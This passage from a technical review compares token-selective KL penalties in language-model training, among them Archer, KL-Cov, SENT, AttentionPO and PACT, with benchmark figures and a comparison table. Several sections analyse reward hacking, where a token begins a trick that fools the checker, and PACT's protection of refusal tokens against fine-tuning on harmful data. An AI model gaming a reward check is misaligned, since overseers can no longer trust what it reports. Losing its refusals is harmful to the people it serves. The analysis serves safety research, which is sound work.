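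With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AttentionPO won 60.8 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 on AlpacaEval after correction for length, against 49.0 percent for DPO. On Arena-Hard, another test of instruction following, AttentionPO scored 52.1 percent and DPO 54.0 percent. When training started from a less thoroughly trained version of Llama, AttentionPO did much better than DPO on Arena-Hard and slightly worse on AlpacaEval. The experiments measure the quality of the answers, not reward hacking, so they don't test the main argument for the stricter penalty.

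*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a method for protecting refusals during supervised fine-tuning on data that includes harmful examples. PACT selects vocabulary items instead of positions. To find these items, the team had a safety-trained model respond to harmful questions and looked for tokens it assigned more probability than its base version did. The top 50 included "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant".

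These tokens influence refusals. Adding 5 to their logits in the base model cut the rate of harmful responses from 33.5 to 0.5 percent, while doing the same for 50 random tokens gave a rate of 35.0 percent. During fine-tuning, PACT penalizes changes in the relative probabilities of the 50 tokens and gives more weight to those that separated the two models most.

Wang and colleagues first tried a uniform KL penalty. A weak penalty let the probability of the safety tokens fall, so the model complied with harmful requests, while a strong one constrained every token and kept the model from learning its new task. Their ablation shows the first problem on a news classification task with 10 percent harmful data. The uniform penalty gave 89.3 percent accuracy, close to the 89.9 percent without a penalty, but the model still responded harmfully to 73.0 percent of prompts from HarmBench, a safety test.

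Selecting tokens solved only a small part of the problem. Restricting the penalty to the 50 safety tokens lowered the harmful rate to 69.0 percent, and weighting them by importance lowered it to 51.5 percent. Changing the reference produced the largest improvement, lowering the rate to 10.5 percent. A safety-trained model that reads a harmful request and the beginning of a harmful answer may itself predict more harmful text, so staying close to it offers little protection. PACT therefore mixes in the predictions that the reference model makes when it sees the answer so far but not the request.

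### The methods compared

The table summarizes the six main methods. "Free" means that βₜ is zero or nearly zero.

| Method | Selection rule | Baseline | Gain | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassoyan and colleagues | Free where the reference model is uncertain | Uniform penalty with weight 5 | Better eight-digit addition; slight over nine seeds | Fails if the exponent is too high |
| Archer | Free on the most uncertain 20%; 0.001 on the rest | GRPO without a penalty | Maths, 4B: 61.6% → 67.1% | Code score falls by about 3 points at a weight of 0.005 |
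| KL-Cov | Penalize the 0.02% with the highest covariance | GRPO or Dr.GRPO | Maths: 0.3 points in one rerun, 5.6 in another | No pull towards the original model |
| SENT | Free on the most uncertain 20%; 0.5 or 2 on the rest | GRPO | Maths, 1.5B: 35.4% → 43.8% | Responses 63% longer |
| AttentionPO | Stricter where the model's own verdict pays attention | DPO | AlpacaEval: 49.0% → 60.8% | Two extra passes per example; lower Arena-Hard score |
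| PACT | Penalize 50 safety tokens | Fine-tuning without a penalty | Harmful responses: 95.0% → 13.5% | Accuracy 89.9% → 89.1%; extra reference pass |

Only AttentionPO keeps the total weight fixed. Every other comparison changes the overall strength of the penalty as well as its placement, and Archer, SENT and PACT also change other parts of training. The results show that some of these combinations of changes work well, but they are weak evidence for any one rule for selecting tokens. A better test would include a control that penalizes the same number of randomly chosen tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes a control of this type for Clip-Cov, a method related to KL-Cov that removes the gradients of high-covariance tokens instead of penalizing them.

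PACT's trade-off between accuracy and safety also depends on the data. With no harmful examples in the news task, it lowered accuracy from 90.9 to 88.6 percent and harmful responses only from 8.0 to 6.0 percent. On sentiment classification with 10 percent harmful data, it lowered accuracy by about three points but cut harmful responses from 95.0 to 20.5 percent. On the same task, Qi and colleagues' position weights, which protect the first five tokens, left harmful responses at 45.5 percent.

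### Do the two camps contradict each other?

Much of the disagreement is only apparent. SENT removes the penalty at uncertain positions and, among the remaining tokens, tightens it on those with high covariance, so one method can combine the advice from Archer and KL-Cov. PACT applies to refusals, which a maths reward would rarely affect.

The two approaches conflict when a token is both uncertain and decisive, because Vassoyan and colleagues would loosen the penalty there and Huang and colleagues would tighten it. The better choice depends on whether the reference model or the new training signal is more likely to be right at that token. In the addition task, the reference model had not been trained on such long numbers, and the reward was always correct. In PACT's experiments, the reference model could already refuse, and the new data trained it to comply.

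In the running example, the optimal probability of "minus" is 0.45 at βₜ = 0.5 and nearly 1 at βₜ = 0.05. If "minus" is right, loosening the penalty this much raises the share of correct responses by about 55 percentage points. If "minus" begins a trick that fools the checker, loosening replaces the same share of honest responses with tricks. When one trick does ten times as much harm as one extra correct response does good, loosening is worthwhile only if the reward is right in more than 10 of 11 such choices.

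Entropy can't distinguish the two cases, because the model may be equally uncertain in both. GARDO's rule for images addresses the reliability of the reward more directly by penalizing samples whose rewards are doubtful. A similar rule for text could loosen the penalty on uncertain tokens only in responses whose answers have passed an independent check.

The experiments with loosened penalties had fairly reliable rewards. For programming, Archer even favoured datasets with extra test cases, which let fewer wrong solutions pass. These experiments don't show that loosening the penalty on uncertain tokens is safe when a reward model or a language model judge supplies the score. PACT's results also don't show that protecting 50 tokens can withstand a reward for harmful behaviour, since the method has been tested only on supervised data.

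### When the rule misses the token that matters

A loosening rule can fail to loosen the penalty at a token where the reference model is confident and wrong. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty doesn't deal with overconfidence. If the vocabulary has 50 characters and the reference model is 99.9 percent sure of the wrong one, its certainty is about 0.998, and roughly three quarters of the penalty still applies at m = 150. DAPO overturned many confident predictions when it improved Qwen's maths, so such tokens may be common enough to matter.

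The opposite mistake is to remove the penalty from a token that begins an exploit. If the reference model chooses that token once in a thousand times at an uncertain position, making it certain takes a local shift of 6.9 nats, which Archer would not penalize. KL-Cov would also miss the token, because it selects only those with the highest covariance scores. In the example above, a rewarded token with a probability of 0.001 scores about −20, and it still scores only 0.9 once it is nearly certain.

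Archer and SENT also use the current model's entropy, which changes during training. A decisive token may start out free of the penalty because the model is uncertain there. Once the reward has made the model confident, the token drops out of the top 20 percent by entropy, and the penalty starts to pull the model's prediction back towards the reference model's. This hardly matters with Archer's weight of 0.001 when the reward is consistent, but SENT's much larger weights could undo some useful learning. Vassoyan and colleagues avoid this by using the reference model's entropy, which stays fixed for any given text.

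The cut-off also affects accuracy. When Archer freed the top 10 percent of tokens instead of the top 20 percent, average maths accuracy for Qwen3-4B fell from 67.1 to 65.8 percent. Freeing 30 percent gave 66.9 percent. Freeing slightly too many tokens therefore does less harm than freeing too few, at least when the reward is reliable and accuracy is the only concern.

PACT's penalty misses a different kind of change because it compares probabilities within the list of 50 tokens. If the trainer rescales both models' probabilities to add up to one within the list, the penalty depends only on the listed tokens' relative probabilities. "I" could fall from 0.8 to 0.008 and "cannot" from 0.1 to 0.001 without changing the penalty. The listed tokens' logits stayed much closer to their original values than in ordinary fine-tuning, so this didn't happen on a large scale in the experiments. Still, a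 refusal in another language would presumably depend on tokens that a list compiled from English responses leaves out.

A model's predictions at a token can also change when training leaves that token out, because updates from other tokens change the shared weights. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) describes a form of supervised fine-tuning that leaves tokens with high entropy and high KL divergence out of the loss. Predictions at these tokens still drifted and lost entropy, so the method adds a KL penalty on exactly those tokens. Archer instead applies a reward gradient but no KL penalty at its most uncertain tokens.

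A rule that acts on very few tokens may have none to act on when training fails. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Clip-Cov's accuracy on a maths benchmark fell from 60.8 to 0.2 percent within 400 updates and never recovered. Nearly every response was failing by then, so rewards differed too little to provide much to learn from, and in most updates around the collapse no tokens met the covariance rule.
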